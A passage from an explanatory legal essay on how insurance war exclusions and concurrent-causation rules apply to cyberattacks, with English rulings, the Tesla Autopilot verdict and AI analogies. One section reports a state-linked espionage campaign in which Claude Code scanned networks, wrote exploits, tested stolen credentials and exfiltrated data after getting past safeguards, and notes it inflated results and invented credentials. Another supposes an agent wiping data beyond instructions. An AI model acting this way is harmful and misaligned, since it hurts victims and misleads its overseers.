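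This could have left a policyholder unpaid for a long time. After NotPetya, a company with wiped computers would have waited 233 days, until the White House blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023).

The 2023 A versions drop the rule against payment. They require both sides to consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available to them, which may include a government's attribution. A security company's report could therefore count. The clauses do not set a standard of proof or name anyone to settle the matter when the two sides disagree about the evidence.

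The B versions leave out the attribution paragraph but are otherwise identical. Lloyd's wants exclusions to address attribution, but it agreed to consider clauses that do not, as the association explained in *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023). A syndicate needs Lloyd's approval to use a B version, and must either show that it has agreed another way of settling attribution with its policyholders or explain why none is needed. Beazley, Mosaic, AIG and Zurich have also written clauses without attribution wording, according to the association's list of assessed wordings, *Cyber War Clauses* (2025). Under such a clause, the insurer would normally still have to prove that a state was responsible, but the contract would give a court no guidance on the evidence.

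### The campaign that Anthropic reported

In mid-September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its coding agent. It published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

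The campaign had five main contributors:

- The sponsor was the Chinese state, according to Anthropic, which did not describe what the state had ordered or paid for.
- The operators chose the targets. They also approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and other credentials, and the final selection of data to take.
- Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data by its value to intelligence officers.
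- Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the campaign from starting. Its monitoring later picked up the sustained activity, and over ten days it traced the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.
- The victims' defences failed at the few organisations that the group got into.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes making the final decision about what to take. Anthropic based its conclusion partly on speed. At its peak, the campaign sent several requests per second, faster than a person could type them.

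Outside experts doubted the figure. *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, in Live Science, reports that Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the campaign looked like a hybrid, with an AI system working under human direction, and that existing automation could achieve similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but suspected that Anthropic had overstated the autonomy, noting that state-backed groups had automated parts of their work for years. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but the largely self-driven coordination was new. Anthropic's own findings partly support the sceptics. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented data, including credentials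 that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

Even if Anthropic's figure is right, it measures Claude's share of the work, not how much each contributor affected the outcome. An operator's two-minute approval was a but-for cause of the intrusion that followed, because the attack was paused until the operator gave it. Hours of automated scanning may not have been a but-for cause, if the group could have used other software or more staff. Claude is more plausibly a but-for cause of the campaign's scale, since the group might not have had enough people to attack 30 organisations at once.

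### Whether the clauses exclude the espionage

Suppose that one of the breached companies had a cyber insurance policy containing LMA5564A, the strictest of the current model clauses. The attackers copied information, so the only question left is whether the insurer can prove that a state directed or controlled them. If it can, the exclusion applies, regardless of the size of the loss or Claude's share of the work.

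SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attribution, but Anthropic's published findings do not explain how it linked the group to China. An insurer would want that evidence, but Anthropic holds the account records, and the clause only requires the two sides to consider evidence "available to them". The insurer would also have to show that a state directed or controlled the group, whereas the 2021 version of the clause covered anyone acting "on behalf of" a state. Sponsorship alone would not be enough, because a government could fund a group of hackers without choosing their targets.

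Under LMA5567A, the company would probably keep its cover even if China's role were beyond doubt. Stealing a manufacturer's designs may cost the manufacturer a lot of money, but it does not stop a country from functioning. A theft from a government agency is different because it might seriously damage the country's security.

That possibility could also affect the private victims. The clause excludes loss from a cyber operation that creates an impacted state, but it has no rule for counting operations. If the attack on 30 organisations was one operation, a chemical company could lose its cover because the same attackers had stolen defence secrets from an agency in its country. If each intrusion was a separate operation, the company would be paid. The intrusions shared operators and software, which suggests one operation, but they had separate targets and approvals, which suggests several.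 Zurich and Mondelez similarly argued over whether NotPetya was one event or two, but settled without resolving it.

### If the campaign had destroyed data

Suppose the same group uses the same agents to plant destructive software in a supplier's updates, as the NotPetya attackers did. In country A, the software shuts down most hospitals and payment systems for two weeks and wipes a manufacturer's computers. It spreads from A to country B, where it wipes a shipping company's computers but does little other damage. Both companies' insurance policies include the LMA5567A clause.

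The insurers first have to prove that a state directed or controlled the operation. If the attackers turn out to be a criminal gang, the clause does not apply and both companies keep their cover, even though A has suffered a national emergency.

If a state was responsible, the next question is whether the cyberattack was part of a war. LMA5567A defines war as armed conflict involving physical force, so a cyberattack alone is not war. But if the attacking state was already fighting A and the cyberattack was part of that conflict, both companies lose their cover. The insurers do not have to show major harm to A, and the exception for bystanders does not help the shipping company. Under LMA5567A, a court that held Russia responsible for NotPetya and saw the attack as part of Russia's conflict with Ukraine would have had strong grounds to rule against Merck.

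Outside war, the size of the harm becomes decisive. Two weeks without most hospitals and payments would very likely make A an impacted state, so the manufacturer loses its cover. B suffered little, so the shipping company is a bystander and keeps its cover. If the insurers prove the state's role, the model clauses give these results:

| Loss | LMA5564A | LMA5565A and LMA5566A | LMA5567A |
|---|---|---|---|
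| Copied data, no major harm to any state | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Manufacturer's wiped computers in A | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Shipping company's wiped computers in B | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Either company's wiped computers, attack part of a war | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The location rule can produce odd results. If the shipping company kept its bookings on a cloud provider's server in A, it would lose cover for the damage to that server, perhaps without knowing where the server was. The manufacturer would keep its cover for any computers it had in B. Some insurers' own clauses also treat an attack differently if it harms only the policyholder. Under one AIG clause, an attack that harmed only a national payment company would not trigger the impacted-state exclusion, even if payments stopped across the country.

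A state that sets an agent a goal and lets it work out the method is usually still carrying out a cyber operation, because the definition depends on whether a state used, directed or controlled the computer system. The harder case is an agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by wiping computers when its operators wanted only to steal data.

Under the 2023 definition, the planned copying is enough to make this a cyber operation. The insurer then has to show only that the operation caused major harm to A, not that anyone intended the harm. Copying did not count under the 2021 definition, so the policyholder could argue that a state uses a computer "to" destroy information only if destruction is its purpose, and that the agents' unplanned wiping therefore fell outside the clause. The association largely removed that argument by adding the word "copy", although its bulletins do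 not suggest that it had AI agents in mind.

If no state was involved and an agent's misaligned behaviour alone destroyed the data, none of these exclusions would apply, though an exclusion for AI might.

### Whether AI makes attribution harder

*AI Lets One Attacker Look Like A Nation-State* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Jake Bernardes, chief information security officer at Gambit Security, argues that AI agents let one unskilled attacker look like a nation state. If he is right, scale and skill are now weaker evidence that a state is involved. Anthropic's findings partly support him. The espionage group reached a scale typical of state operations with little human effort, and Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could now do the same. The group also relied mostly on freely available tools, which give investigators less evidence of who was responsible than malware that only one group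 is known to use.

An insurer could therefore mistake a criminal for a state, or a state for a criminal. Because the insurer has to prove attribution, an uncertain result should favour the policyholder. But the policyholder may have to wait for its money while the insurer investigates. Simmons & Simmons suggests that insurers may pay for the immediate response to a breach during that time while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim.

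A destructive attack in March 2026 shows that investigators can rely on evidence other than the malware. On 11 March a group calling itself Handala claimed to have wiped thousands of devices at an American medical technology company, which The Record identified as Stryker. Eight days later the US Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites belonging to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, including the one where Handala had made its claim. The department described Handala as one of several public personas of a hacking unit in the ministry, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026).

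The FBI had linked the websites through internet addresses in Iran, shared pages for leaking stolen data and a common method of operating. Almost none of this evidence would have changed if an AI system had written the malware. The case therefore weighs against the idea that AI prevents attribution in general, but it is weak evidence about AI-made malware because the Justice Department did not mention AI. The attackers had also made attribution easier by announcing themselves. A court might still want more evidence, because the department's announcement tied the group to this attack mainly through the group's own claim of responsibility, and hackers can claim other people's work. Simmons & Simmons calls a group's open allegiance to a state a useful indicator, but not proof, that the state sponsored the attack.

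If the victim of such an attack had a policy with LMA5567A, the insurer would argue that the attack was part of a war, which would make the amount of harm irrelevant. The Justice Department dated the start of the conflict between the United States and Iran to 28 February 2026, and Handala called the attack retaliation for cyberattacks on Iran and its allies. If that argument failed, the insurer would have to show major harm to the United States. Rafati's *FBI Seizes MOIS Leak Sites After Handala Attack Hit Hospitals* reports that, according to prosecutors, the attack disrupted emergency care at hospitals in Maryland. Health care is an essential service under the clause, but this disruption would probably not amount to major harm to the functioning of the whole country.

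Even firm attribution may not help an insurer apply a war exclusion. In August 2026 the United States announced charges against 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard over intrusions into businesses. In *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, Rosanes (2026) concluded that cyber policies should probably cover such losses, but warned that delays in attribution could hold up claims.

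### The Nord Stream ruling

No court appears to have ruled on the new cyber clauses, which Simmons & Simmons described in March 2026 as "largely untested". The closest decision concerns the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea, which were damaged by explosions in 2022. In *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A* (2026), the pipelines' owner claimed €580 million from its insurers. Dame Clare Moulder dismissed the claim in the High Court on 6 July 2026.

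The policy excluded loss "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through, or in consequences of war". Mishcon de Reya's *War risks exclusions and indirect causation after Nord Stream* (2026) says that under this wording the war only had to be a significant contributing factor, not the proximate cause. Solicitors Journal's *Nord Stream v Lloyd's* reports that the judge considered each possible culprit in turn and found that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a significant cause in every scenario, so she did not need to decide who was responsible. The invasion might have removed the fear of Russian retaliation, provided a motive for revenge, or made Russia's gas revenues a target.

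In Merck's case, the New Jersey judges had also left attribution open, but the policyholder won. Moulder also considered what would follow if a state had been responsible. She concluded from press accounts and a German court ruling that someone within the military command had probably approved any Ukrainian operation. An English court might accept similar evidence in a dispute over a cyberattack, without waiting for a formal government attribution.

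The ruling could also give insurers a way around the attribution paragraph. The 2021 cyber clause used almost the same causal words as the Nord Stream policy, and the 2023 clauses keep "directly or indirectly" for losses arising from war. An insurer that could not identify a hacker might therefore argue that the attack would not have happened without the war, whoever was behind it.

A policyholder could reply that the clause deals with wartime cyber operations in a separate paragraph, which requires proof of a state's involvement and does not contain the words "directly or indirectly". If the war paragraph already applied to every cyberattack with some connection to a war, the separate paragraph would have little purpose. This is a good answer when the suspects are all states, but it is weaker when they might include volunteers who took a side in the war and acted without orders, because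 the separate paragraph does not deal with them. If a court accepted the insurer's argument, a company attacked during a war could lose its cover even if nobody identified the attacker.

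## The Exeter bomb and the pandemic claims: two English rulings on combined causes

In *The University of Exeter v Allianz Insurance PLC*, decided less than three years before the Nord Stream ruling, English judges applied a war exclusion to an explosion that happened 76 years after the war had ended. The damage had two causes, decades apart, and both were necessary. An earlier case, about business losses in the COVID-19 pandemic, involved perhaps a million causes, and the loss would have happened even if any one of them had been absent. In both cases the judges had to decide whether the contributing events were concurrent causes, and what the insurer then owed.

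### A bomb from 1942

In the spring of 1942, German aircraft bombed Exeter. One 1,000-kilogram bomb landed on farmland outside the city and did not explode. In about 2012, University of Exeter halls of residence were built about 200 metres away. Builders dug up the bomb on 26 February 2021, and the emergency services cleared the area, eventually out to 400 metres.

An army disposal team found the fuse badly corroded and could not rule out a booby trap. Moving the bomb through built-up areas to a disposal site was impractical. The equipment for steaming out the explosive was out of service, and that method could have taken several days during a lockdown. The team decided to try to blow open the casing without setting off the explosive inside, although it reported that a full explosion was "highly likely". Workers packed 400 tonnes of sand around the bomb and dug trenches to limit the shock.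 On the evening of 27 February the whole bomb went off and damaged the halls.

The university claimed on its policy with Allianz for the damage and for the disruption of rehousing its students. The policy excluded loss "occasioned by war". Allianz refused to pay and then sued the university, asking the court to declare that it was entitled to refuse. Both sides agreed that "occasioned by" meant proximately caused by, and that dropping the bomb was an act of war. The court therefore had to decide whether dropping the bomb was a proximate cause of damage done 79 years later.

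### Why there were two causes

The trial judge decided that the dropping of the bomb was the only proximate cause. He first excluded the detonation, because reasonable human actions do not generally count as new causes. The Court of Appeal doubted this reasoning, since excluding one of two candidates leaves only the other to choose. But the trial judge had also given a fallback answer, that the dropping and the detonation were concurrent causes of about equal weight, and the appeal judges agreed with that.

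Lord Justice Coulson, who wrote the judgment, reasoned that neither event would have caused the loss without the other. The bomb put the explosive on the site, and the explosive had not weakened with time, but it might never have exploded if left alone. The attempt to make it safe set it off. Together, the two events made the damage inevitable in the ordinary course of events.

The disposal team's decision was deliberate, but it did not break the chain of causation between the bomb and the damage. Anyone who finds a large unexploded bomb must make a series of choices about how to neutralise it. According to Coulson, those choices would affect causation only if one of them broke the chain, for example through negligence, and nobody had criticised the team. The tort doctrine of superseding causes would probably give the same result, because the team was trying to prevent harm. A later act can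 thus be a proximate cause without displacing the earlier cause.

### Why the exclusion won

Finding two causes was enough to defeat the claim because of a rule from *Wayne Tank and Pump Company Ltd v Employers Liability Assurance Corporation Ltd*, decided in 1973. An employee had left newly installed, untested equipment switched on overnight. The equipment was defective, and the resulting fire burned down a factory. The policy covered the employee's carelessness but excluded the defect. There would have been no fire if the equipment had been sound, or if the employee had switched it off.

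The insurer did not have to pay. Lord Justice Cairns explained that an exception frees the insurer from losses the policy would otherwise cover, and that the cover does not make the insurer liable for a loss within the exception. This reasoning underlies the English default rule that a loss is not covered when an insured cause and an excluded cause contribute about equally.

The insurer must pay, however, if the policy doesn't mention the second cause. In *The Miss Jay Jay* (1987), a yacht sank because of both rough seas and bad design. The policy covered the seas and neither covered nor excluded the design, so the insurer had to pay. The university was in a worse position than the yacht owner only because Allianz's policy excluded war.

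### Testing the court's answer

The university argued that the detonation in 2021 was the only proximate cause. Its barrister, David Pliener, pointed out that other parts of the policy excluded losses "directly or indirectly caused" by certain events, but the war exclusion did not use those words. He also thought it implausible that the parties had wars from the distant past in mind. He suggested that on Allianz's reading, the exclusion might apply to damage from a spear left over from the Battle of Hastings.

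Coulson gave these points "some superficial force" but thought the university had conceded too much for them to succeed. It had accepted that "occasioned by" called for the ordinary proximate cause test, so the missing words made no difference. A leading textbook stated that war could not proximately cause a loss after hostilities had ended, citing an American case about a journalist killed four days after the fighting stopped in the Suez crisis of 1956. But Pliener accepted that there was no such fixed rule. Since the end of the war was not decisive in itself, Coulson saw no principled way to distinguish four years from forty, or eight from eighty.

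Pliener's other main argument was that the bomb had lain in the ground for almost 80 years without harming anybody, and what changed in 2021 was the decision to open it. Coulson replied that this treated the buried bomb as part of the normal state of affairs. If one starts from the farmland as it was before the raid, the bomb was the first change, the building of the halls was the second and the attempt to open the casing was the third. He also noted Pliener's admission that the case would have been harder to argue if the bomb had exploded as soon as the builders hit it. It was pure luck that it did not, and that luck could not make the later events the sole cause.

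The physical facts support this answer. All the force that damaged the halls came from the bomb, and the team would not have been there without it. The detonation was a response to the first cause, so the two were not independent events.

The weighing of the two causes is less convincing. Coulson showed that each was necessary, but so were many other things, including his own second change, the building of the halls. The dropping and the detonation stood out partly because neither side had proposed another cause. Coulson did not explain by what measure an air raid and a disposal operation are equal. The comparison mattered because Allianz would have had to pay if the detonation had clearly outweighed the dropping.

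The older ship cases also fit imperfectly. In *Leyland Shipping*, the torpedo had already damaged the ship before the wind and tide sank it. At Exeter there was no damage until 2021, and for 70 years the halls did not exist. Coulson accepted that the loss did not follow in the ordinary course of events from the dropping alone, since a bomb ordinarily explodes when it lands, but he answered that judges may apply the inevitability test to causes in combination. That is correct, but almost any loss looks inevitable once the combination includes the event that triggered it, so the test does little to show which earlier events belong in the combination.

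In *Concurrent causation continued in University of Exeter v Allianz*, Aaron Le Marquer, who represents policyholders at the law firm Stewarts, identified a good argument that the university did not make. Coulson had remarked that this policy's exclusions were part of the definition of what it covered, and did not take away cover that would otherwise have existed. Le Marquer asked whether the university could therefore have argued that war was an uninsured cause, like the yacht's bad design, rather than an excluded one. Lawyers could describe most exclusions this way, however, which would leave little of the *Wayne Tank* rule. The argument is still open to a future claimant, and there may be one, because the Ministry of Defence has helped to make safe about 60 unexploded wartime bombs a year since 2010.

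### The pandemic claims and the but-for test

The UK Supreme Court decided *FCA v Arch* in January 2021. None of the causes in that case passed the but-for test, whereas both causes in the Exeter case did. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, brought the test case for businesses that had lost income in the pandemic and whose insurers would not pay. The outcome affected up to 370,000 policyholders, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021).

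Many of the policies covered business interruption following a case of a serious infectious disease within 25 miles of the premises. By March 2020, COVID-19 had reached most of these areas. But the government ordered businesses to close in response to all the cases in the country, and the insurers argued that the few cases near any one business had made no difference.

Suppose a café in Norwich has such a policy. To apply the but-for test, a judge imagines no cases within 25 miles of the café, with every other case in the country unchanged. The government would probably still have closed all the cafés, including those in Norwich, so the local cases were not a but-for cause and the claim fails. Claims from cafés in Leeds and Bristol fail for the same reason. About 20 circles of that size cover roughly all of England. A judge who considered them one at a time could conclude that no local outbreak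 caused the closures, although the outbreaks together obviously did.

### The bus and the million causes

Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, accepted that the but-for test works in the vast majority of cases, but gave examples where it does not. One was the familiar pair of fires. Another, adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton and closer to the pandemic, was a group of 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough.

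None of the 20 people was necessary to push the bus over the cliff, since the other 19 would have managed without them. None was sufficient either, because nobody could have done it alone. If a cause had to be a but-for cause, nobody's pushing would have caused the bus to fall, a conclusion the judges called absurd. They thought it appropriate to describe each person's involvement as a cause.

The NESS test, which the first section explained with three factors, gives the same result. If 13 people are enough, any one pusher together with 12 others forms a sufficient set, and without that pusher the remaining 12 are too few. Each of the 20 is therefore a necessary element of some sufficient set. (Audita, a method of calculation discussed later, gives each pusher a number instead of a yes or no.)

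The judges treated the cases of disease in the same way. Each case that had occurred by the time the government acted was a separate and equally effective cause of the restrictions. A business therefore had to prove only that at least one case had occurred within 25 miles of it by then. The other cases were uninsured, but the policies did not exclude them, so the rule from *The Miss Jay Jay* applied and the insurers had to pay. Lord Briggs, who agreed with the result, observed that earlier disputes had involved two or three concurrent causes and this one approaching a million, but he saw no reason why the same reasoning could not apply to so many.

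Lord Briggs would have accepted the High Court's simpler approach of reading the clauses as covering the whole epidemic once the disease came within 25 miles. The majority thought the clauses covered only the local cases, so they needed the theory of a million equal causes to reach the same result.

### The insurers' objections

The insurer MS Amlin argued that an event cannot have caused a loss that would have happened anyway. Its barrister challenged the FCA to find an insurance case in which a policyholder had won without passing the but-for test. The FCA found some cases about legal costs. In one, the same lawyers defended an insured company director and an uninsured co-defendant. The insurer had to pay costs that related to both, even though the co-defendant's defence would have required them anyway. Lord Briggs doubted that these cases had any lesson outside their own field, and the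 argument relies more on the bus example.

Another insurer, QBE, had a better objection. It was willing to drop the but-for test but wanted the court to weigh all the local cases together against all the cases elsewhere. On that approach, the cases elsewhere far outweighed the local ones.

The judges replied that weighing would be unworkable, because the policies gave no basis for deciding whether 50%, 40% or 30% of the cases had to be local. Weighing would also make a café's cover depend on how many people had fallen ill far away, so a few more cases outside the circle could cancel a claim even though nothing inside it had changed. Nor could the loss be divided, because the café was closed in response to all the cases at once, and the insured cases either caused that closure or did not.

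This answers QBE's argument about what the policies mean, but the result is still generous to policyholders. A business with one local case recovers as much as a business with a thousand. The insurers gave the example of a trawler that passes within 25 miles of the Isles of Scilly with one infected person aboard. The judges said that nobody would realistically read the clause as covering a person who merely passed through without any contact with residents. That reasoning excludes the trawler, but a single infected resident would still count. This result came largely from the insurers' own wording, which set a fixed radius and did not exclude the effects of cases outside it.

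### Limits on the reasoning

The judges tied their reasoning to the insurance contracts. Scholars disagree about whether someone who adds a teaspoon of water to a flood is one of its causes. Richard Wright, who developed the NESS test, thinks they are, but would not usually hold them liable. Lords Hamblen and Leggatt said the answer depends on why someone is asking. In an insurance claim, fault is irrelevant and the only issue is what risk the insurer accepted. Lord Briggs added that this is quite different from deciding what harm a wrongdoer must compensate for.

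The insured cause must also be comparable in effect to the other causes. The judges imagined a travel agency that had to close its office after already losing nearly all its customers because of travel restrictions. If those restrictions were the sole proximate cause of the lost business, a policy covering only losses from the office closure would pay nothing.

An insurer can still reduce its payment for losses that would have happened for unrelated reasons. Suppose the government closes a restaurant that would have lost customers to the pandemic anyway. The insurer cannot reduce its payment for those lost customers, because the pandemic caused both the closure and the drop in customers. But if the restaurant's star chef was about to leave for unrelated reasons, the insurer can reduce its payment to reflect the customers the restaurant would have lost as a result.

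The court overruled a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel to reach this position. Hurricanes had damaged both the hotel and the city around it, and the insurer did not have to pay for business that the hotel would have lost even if it had been undamaged. Leggatt, who had been one of the arbitrators in that dispute, and Hamblen, the judge who had upheld their award, both now said they had been wrong.

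Later judges have applied the reasoning to smaller areas. According to ICLR, a publisher of law reports, one court ruled that the reasoning applies however small the radius, even where the policy covers only disease at the premises.

### North American rules

California and several other American states use the efficient proximate cause rule. When a covered peril and an excluded peril combine, the insurer pays for the whole loss if the covered peril was the predominant cause. In *Sabella v. Wisler* (1963), a contractor had built a house on poorly compacted ground and laid its sewer pipe carelessly. The pipe broke, water soaked into the ground and the house sank. The policy excluded damage from settling, but the California Supreme Court ruled for the owners because the broken pipe was the efficient cause.

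Insurers try to avoid such results with anti-concurrent-causation clauses. A federal appeals court enforced one in *Leonard v. Nationwide* (2007), after Hurricane Katrina damaged a house in Mississippi. The policy covered wind damage but excluded flood damage, even if another peril had contributed "concurrently or in any sequence". The owners could therefore recover for damage caused by wind alone, but not for damage caused by wind and water together. Mississippi's supreme court read similar wording more narrowly two years later, and California's courts do not let insurers use these clauses to avoid the efficient proximate cause rule.

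Canada has rejected the *Wayne Tank* rule. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Derksen c. 539938 Ontario Ltd* (2001), a worker's failure to clear up a site and the use of a truck together caused an accident. The liability policy excluded the truck. Mondaq's *Does Derksen bazooka Wayne Tank* reports that the judges saw no compelling reason to favour the exclusion when causes are concurrent. An insurer that wants the exclusion to prevail has to say so in the policy.

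If the judges' view of the facts at Exeter is right, the choice of rule would largely determine who paid for the halls:

| Rule | Likely result for the university |
|---|---|
| English default rule | No payment |
| Efficient proximate cause | Full payment if the detonation predominated, otherwise none |
| Anti-concurrent-causation clause, where courts enforce it | No payment, even if the dropping was only a minor cause |
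| Canadian rule | Payment of at least part of the loss, unless the policy expressly excludes concurrent causes |

### Applying the rulings to AI, by analogy

The argument here is by analogy, because neither English ruling concerned AI. Suppose a hospital has used an AI agent to manage appointments for six years. The agent has always had a flaw that makes it erase the appointment database when it receives an unusual command. The hospital's engineers discover the flaw, take sensible precautions and run a test meant to disable the command. The test erases the database. The hospital's insurance policy covers accidental loss of data but excludes software defects.

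Under the reasoning in the Exeter case, the flaw and the test are concurrent causes. The six years make no difference, because the flaw was just as dangerous at the end. The engineers' careful decision does not break the chain of causation. The exclusion for defects therefore defeats the claim. If the policy did not mention defects, the hospital would be paid, as the yacht's owner was.

An English railway dispute supports this reading. CMS's *Proximate cause back on track* describes a claim for losses caused by speed restrictions on worn track. The restrictions were the immediate cause, and the trial judge treated the wear as background. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the wear was also a proximate cause because it was the reason for the restrictions, so the exclusion for wear and tear defeated the claim.

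The analogy is weaker if an attacker sends the command, because the disposal team at Exeter was responding sensibly to a danger that the bomb had created, and an attacker is not. The Exeter ruling does not settle how a judge should decide such a case. A judge could find that the attack was the dominant cause, and the insurer would then pay under a policy covering attacks. Another judge could find that the attack and the flaw were equal causes, since the command was harmless without the flaw, and apply the exclusion.

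*FCA v Arch* is the better guide when many similar contributors each add a little. Suppose 500 identical agents send requests to a ticket website, which fails once 300 are active. One contractor runs ten of them. The other 490 would have brought the website down anyway, so the contractor's ten were not a but-for cause of the failure. If the website's insurance policy covers losses caused by that contractor's agents, and neither covers nor excludes losses caused by the others, the Supreme Court's reasoning suggests that the insurer must pay for the whole loss, even though the contractor ran only 2% of the agents.

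The same reasoning could also hurt the website's owner. Suppose the policy covers overloads in general but excludes those caused by that contractor's agents. If all 500 agents are equal causes, the contractor's ten are among them, and the exclusion would generally prevail under *Wayne Tank*. The owner would recover nothing because of ten agents that made no difference to the outcome. A judge might avoid this by reading the exclusion narrowly, since what the parties meant always overrides *Wayne Tank*.

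Treating contributors as equal also requires them to be interchangeable, as the cases of disease were in the government's figures. If one agent found a weakness in the website and told the others how to exploit it, it contributed something they did not. That possibility also matters for the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The ruling also would not make the contractor liable to the website's owner in tort. The owner could use the bus example to argue that the ten agents were a factual cause, but would still have to persuade a court that such a small contributor should pay damages.

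## The Tesla Autopilot verdict: dividing fault between a driver and a carmaker

In the insurance disputes, judges mostly had to decide whether the insurer paid at all, but a jury in a tort case can divide the loss. A federal jury in Miami did this on 1 August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla still owed about $243 million, almost twice what the jury decided the victims' losses were worth, because the jury added punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

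### The crash and its contributors

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. He was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Autopilot was on, with its speed limited to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

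McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). A car travelling at 62 mph covers that distance in about 11 seconds.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design also contributed to the crash. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Tesla still let drivers turn on Autopilot on the mostly unlit, two-lane rural road where the crash happened. The system checked for attention by sensing hands on the wheel. A driver who ignored its warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including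 one on the trip when he crashed. Tesla recorded them but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

Tesla's marketing had the weakest link to the crash. Tesla stated in one commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's prediction, though he had probably watched online videos, one of which showed Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. Tesla's warnings contradicted its marketing. Each time a driver turned on Autosteer, the screen displayed an instruction to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

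### Two accounts of the cause

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had stopped at that sign dozens of times, always by braking himself. Tesla said he was driving the car, since his hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds and his foot was on the accelerator. It also said no car sold in 2019 could have avoided the collision, because automatic braking at the time reacted to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not to the side of one parked off the road. A system that also braked for other obstacles might stop suddenly for ones that did not exist.

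The plaintiffs, Angulo and the representative of Benavides Leon's estate, argued that the design had invited the inattention. Autopilot worked on roads it was unsuited to, and drivers could clear a strikeout in moments, so they learned to rely on it too much. McGee knew that stopping at signs was his job, but he testified that he had expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle. The plaintiffs' experts proposed several changes:

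- blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, as Cadillac already did with its own system
- disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced shutdowns
- sounding an alarm or braking when the car detected an obstacle.

The first two changes would have worked mainly by altering McGee's habits, so the but-for test is hard to apply to them. Mary Cummings, one of the experts, conceded that it was speculative to say whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

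The lack of an alarm gave the plaintiffs a better argument because it did not depend on McGee's habits. While he was reaching for the phone, the car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning. Alan Moore, the other expert, testified that a warning would have given McGee enough time to avoid the crash or at least slow down considerably. Tesla replied that the detection came from "shadow mode", software that gathered data for future features and could not brake or steer. The jury still had to decide whether a reasonably safe design would have responded to what the car detected.

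### Why the driver's fault did not relieve Tesla

According to Exlitem, Tesla called McGee's negligence a superseding cause. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom rejected the argument that McGee was the only cause as a ground for ending the case. She wrote that an injury can have several proximate causes if each contributed substantially, and that McGee's admission of fault did not make him solely responsible. She had to decide only whether a jury could reasonably find Tesla liable.

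Bloom dismissed the claims for manufacturing defects and negligent misrepresentation. The failure-to-warn claim survived, partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in the touchscreen manual (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025). The jurors then found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were each a "legal cause" of the harm (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025).

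The plaintiffs argued that a driver's carelessness relieves a manufacturer of liability only if that carelessness is too bizarre to foresee. A driver-monitoring system exists to control inattention, so a crash caused by inattention is well within the scope of the risk. To show that it had not been reckless, Tesla said its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. This evidence helps Tesla against punitive damages, but it also shows that the company foresaw conduct like McGee's.

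Tesla argued more persuasively that McGee's conduct went beyond carelessness, since he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator. It cited a Florida ruling that a manufacturer is not liable when the person responsible for the injury intentionally misused the product. But McGee did not mean to hit anything. Both sides also agreed that Autopilot stayed on when a driver pressed the accelerator by up to 20%, and that McGee had not pressed it further. They disagreed about whether automatic braking still worked.

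The developer in the invoice case would face the same difficulty if it relied on human approval as a safeguard and its records showed that users routinely approved transfers within a second.

### From 33% to $243 million

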